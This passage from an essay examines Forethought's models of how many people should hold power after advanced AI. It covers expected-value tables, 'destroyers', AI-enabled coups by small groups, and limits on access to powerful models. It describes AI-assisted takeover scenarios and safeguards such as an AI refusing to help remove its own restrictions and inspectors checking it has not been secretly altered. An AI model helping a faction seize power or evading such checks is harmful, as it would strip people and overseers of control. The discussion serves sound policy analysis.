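Even if powerholders coordinate well, having more of them may not increase spending on shared goods. Suppose each powerholder insists on keeping one unit of resources and spends the rest on the shared good. With 1,000 units available, a single ruler would spend 999, while 100 powerholders would together spend 900. If people instead always give the same fraction of their wealth to shared goods, as many seem to do now, the number of powerholders would make no difference.

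A widely shared aim may also be a poor one. People might agree to punish wrongdoers far too harshly. They might also find a better deal within a smaller group. For example, someone who values their nation's good 100 times as much as the world's would rather cooperate with a billion fellow citizens than with 10 billion people of all nations.

Forethought also describes a more speculative way to fund shared goods that wouldn't require sharing power on Earth. If the universe contains huge numbers of beings who reason alike, one ruler's choice is evidence of what the others will choose. A dictator who funds a shared good could therefore expect many distant beings to fund it too, even though they can't communicate. This argument relies on evidential decision theory, under which the right act is the one that would be the best news about the world, and many philosophers reject that theory.

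### Arguing with equals

The calculations so far treat people's values as fixed, but powerholders might also improve each other's values. Like MacAskill, Forethought thinks a sole ruler may reflect less well than people who have to deal with equals. It expects most of the improvement to come from increasing the number of powerholders from one to between ten and 100. But the powerholders would have to spend time together, since having 100 would help no more than having one if each of them stayed at home with flattering AIs.

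A larger group might also include someone who champions a rare but important moral idea. In a draft paper discussed in *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026), the philosophers Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen similarly argue that society benefits when some people develop unusual moral visions, because a few may turn out to be real advances even if most are mistaken. People without power can develop such visions too, but they may lack access to the best AI or fear offending those they depend on.

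Finding such ideas may not require a champion for each one. Forethought imagines "superreflectors", who would tell their AIs to make the best case for every known value system and to invent millions of new ones. If one person in 1,000 is a superreflector, a group of 100 has about a 10 per cent chance of including one, and a group of 10,000 almost certainly does. Forethought guesses that the rate is between one in ten and one in 10,000, so it sees little benefit in having more than about 10,000 powerholders. A single ruler could order the same search, so this is a reason to share power only if most rulers wouldn't order it.

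### When one person can ruin everything

More powerholders also means more chances of including a "destroyer", someone willing and able to ruin the future for everybody. A destroyer might want to spread through space as fast as possible, wasting most of its resources, or might threaten a catastrophe to extort concessions and then carry out the threat. If each powerholder is a destroyer with probability d, the chance that there are none is (1 − d)ᴺ. Multiplying the earlier expected value by this gives the following results for d = 1 in 100,000, with bodhisattvas and rivals still at one in 10,000 each:

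| Powerholders | Expected value without destroyers | Expected value with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.00002 |

Adding people to a small group risks little, because the group probably doesn't include a bodhisattva. Once a group is large enough that it almost certainly includes one, each newcomer adds hardly any benefit and a small risk of losing everything. Adding people would never lower the expected value if there were no destroyers, but with them the expected value peaks at about 0.41 with 15,000 powerholders. If destroyers were ten times as common, the best number of powerholders would fall to about 5,500. Forethought guesses that between one in 100 million and one in 10,000 people are destroyers, and estimates an optimum of about 10,000 powerholders.

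Forethought considers it rather unlikely that one person could ever do so much damage, since others would probably see the danger and prevent it. If there is only a 10 per cent chance that the technology makes it possible, the expected value with a million powerholders is 0.45, close to the maximum of 0.49 with about 28,000, whereas a single ruler still gives 0.0001. Under these assumptions, having far too many powerholders is a much smaller mistake than having far too few.

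### Weak points in the models

Real powerholders wouldn't be a random sample. Forethought acknowledges that a small group that seized power would probably be close-knit, such as employees of one AI company, which would make its members much more alike than the models assume. If 100 powerholders came from ten factions and everyone in a faction had the same values, the group would have only ten chances to include a bodhisattva, and the expected value would be about 0.001 instead of 0.01.

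Selection could also work in favour of a small group. If one member in ten were a bodhisattva and one in ten a rival, ten powerholders would give an expected value of 0.45, slightly more than 10,000 random people would. The choice of powerholders can therefore matter more than their number. But people planning a coup might well believe they were unusually good, and nobody has a reliable way to check.

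The models also judge every future by one value system, the one the author would accept after reflection. Anyone can repeat the calculation with their own values, which makes this choice less arbitrary than it sounds. A rival would swap the two labels and, with p equal to q, get the same answer. However, the calculation gives would-be dictators who are sure of their values no reason to share power, since they would get everything they want by ruling alone and at most half by sharing. It can persuade only people who doubt their own values or don't know who would end up in charge.

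The model of bodhisattvas and rivals also assumes that a galaxy controlled by a rival is worthless, though it might be terrible. If rivals did as much harm with each galaxy as bodhisattvas did good, and the two were equally common, the expected value would be zero no matter how many people held power.

Bargaining is another weak point. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that people with the right values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to people who make them. Majority rule could also be a problem, because a majority can ban things that only a minority cares about. One bodhisattva among 10,000 voters has no galaxy to manage and nothing to trade, and can easily lose every vote. The model of bodhisattvas and rivals therefore fits 10,000 owners better than 10,000 voters, but shared goods seem to require a government that can overrule owners. To get both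 benefits, a society would have to tax people for common projects and still leave minorities enough resources to pursue their own.

Forethought concludes that AI-enabled coups by small groups are a particularly important danger compared with more gradual forms of concentration, such as rising wealth inequality. The model's arithmetic supports this, since going from a million powerholders to ten would lower the expected value from 0.50 to 0.001, while going from eight billion to a million would barely change it. But the second result is small mostly because the model counts only what happens to distant galaxies. It leaves out how people would live with a million powerholders, when about 8,000 people would have no power for each person who did.

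### Should everyone have very powerful AI?

Critics of dispersed power think destroyers could become a danger long before anyone divides up galaxies. If everyone had an unrestricted AI that could design weapons, any of billions of people might be able to do irreparable harm. A nuclear weapon is very expensive and destroys one city, whereas an engineered germ might be much cheaper and kill hundreds of millions of people. Deterrence has worked so far among a few nuclear-armed states, but it would be much less reliable among thousands of groups, some of which might not care whether they survived.

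Finding and shutting down unapproved AI projects would require a lot of power. It would take more surveillance as training became cheaper, and the enforcers would need stronger AI than anyone they policed. A policy of giving everybody powerful AI could therefore end with one or two governments controlling all of it.

One reply is that defences improve too. AI that helps an attacker design a germ could also help others detect it and develop a vaccine, and defenders would have far more resources than a small group of attackers. More than eighty years after Hiroshima, only states have built nuclear weapons, so the most destructive technology doesn't always become available to everyone.

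This makes catastrophe less likely, but the defences would have to work against every such weapon. If there were 20 kinds, and each had an independent 95 per cent chance of being adequately defended against, the chance of being safe from all of them would be only 36 per cent. Defences also take time to build, and developers can't recall a powerful model once people have downloaded it. It would therefore be reckless to release such a model on the assumption that defences will catch up.

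A better reply is that many people can use an AI without having unrestricted control of it. Companies already sell access to their most capable models while limiting what customers can do with them. A legislature could set these limits for more powerful systems, so that anyone could use AI to run a business or challenge government statistics, but not to design a pathogen. Voters could also help decide what the most powerful systems are used for without each having their own.

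This would separate the number of people who share in decisions, which determines the benefits, from the number who could cause a catastrophe, which determines the danger. The calculation with destroyers uses one number for both. With d at 1 in 100,000 and a million people sharing power, the expected value would be 0.50 if only 100 of them had unrestricted access to the most powerful AI, and 0.00002 if all of them did.

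The calculation assumes that those 100 people couldn't use the AI to take power from everyone else. To make such a takeover harder, the AI could refuse to help any one person or office remove its restrictions, and inspectors who answered to the legislature could check that nobody had secretly changed it. These safeguards would have to work against the company that built the AI and the head of state, as well as against terrorists and hackers.
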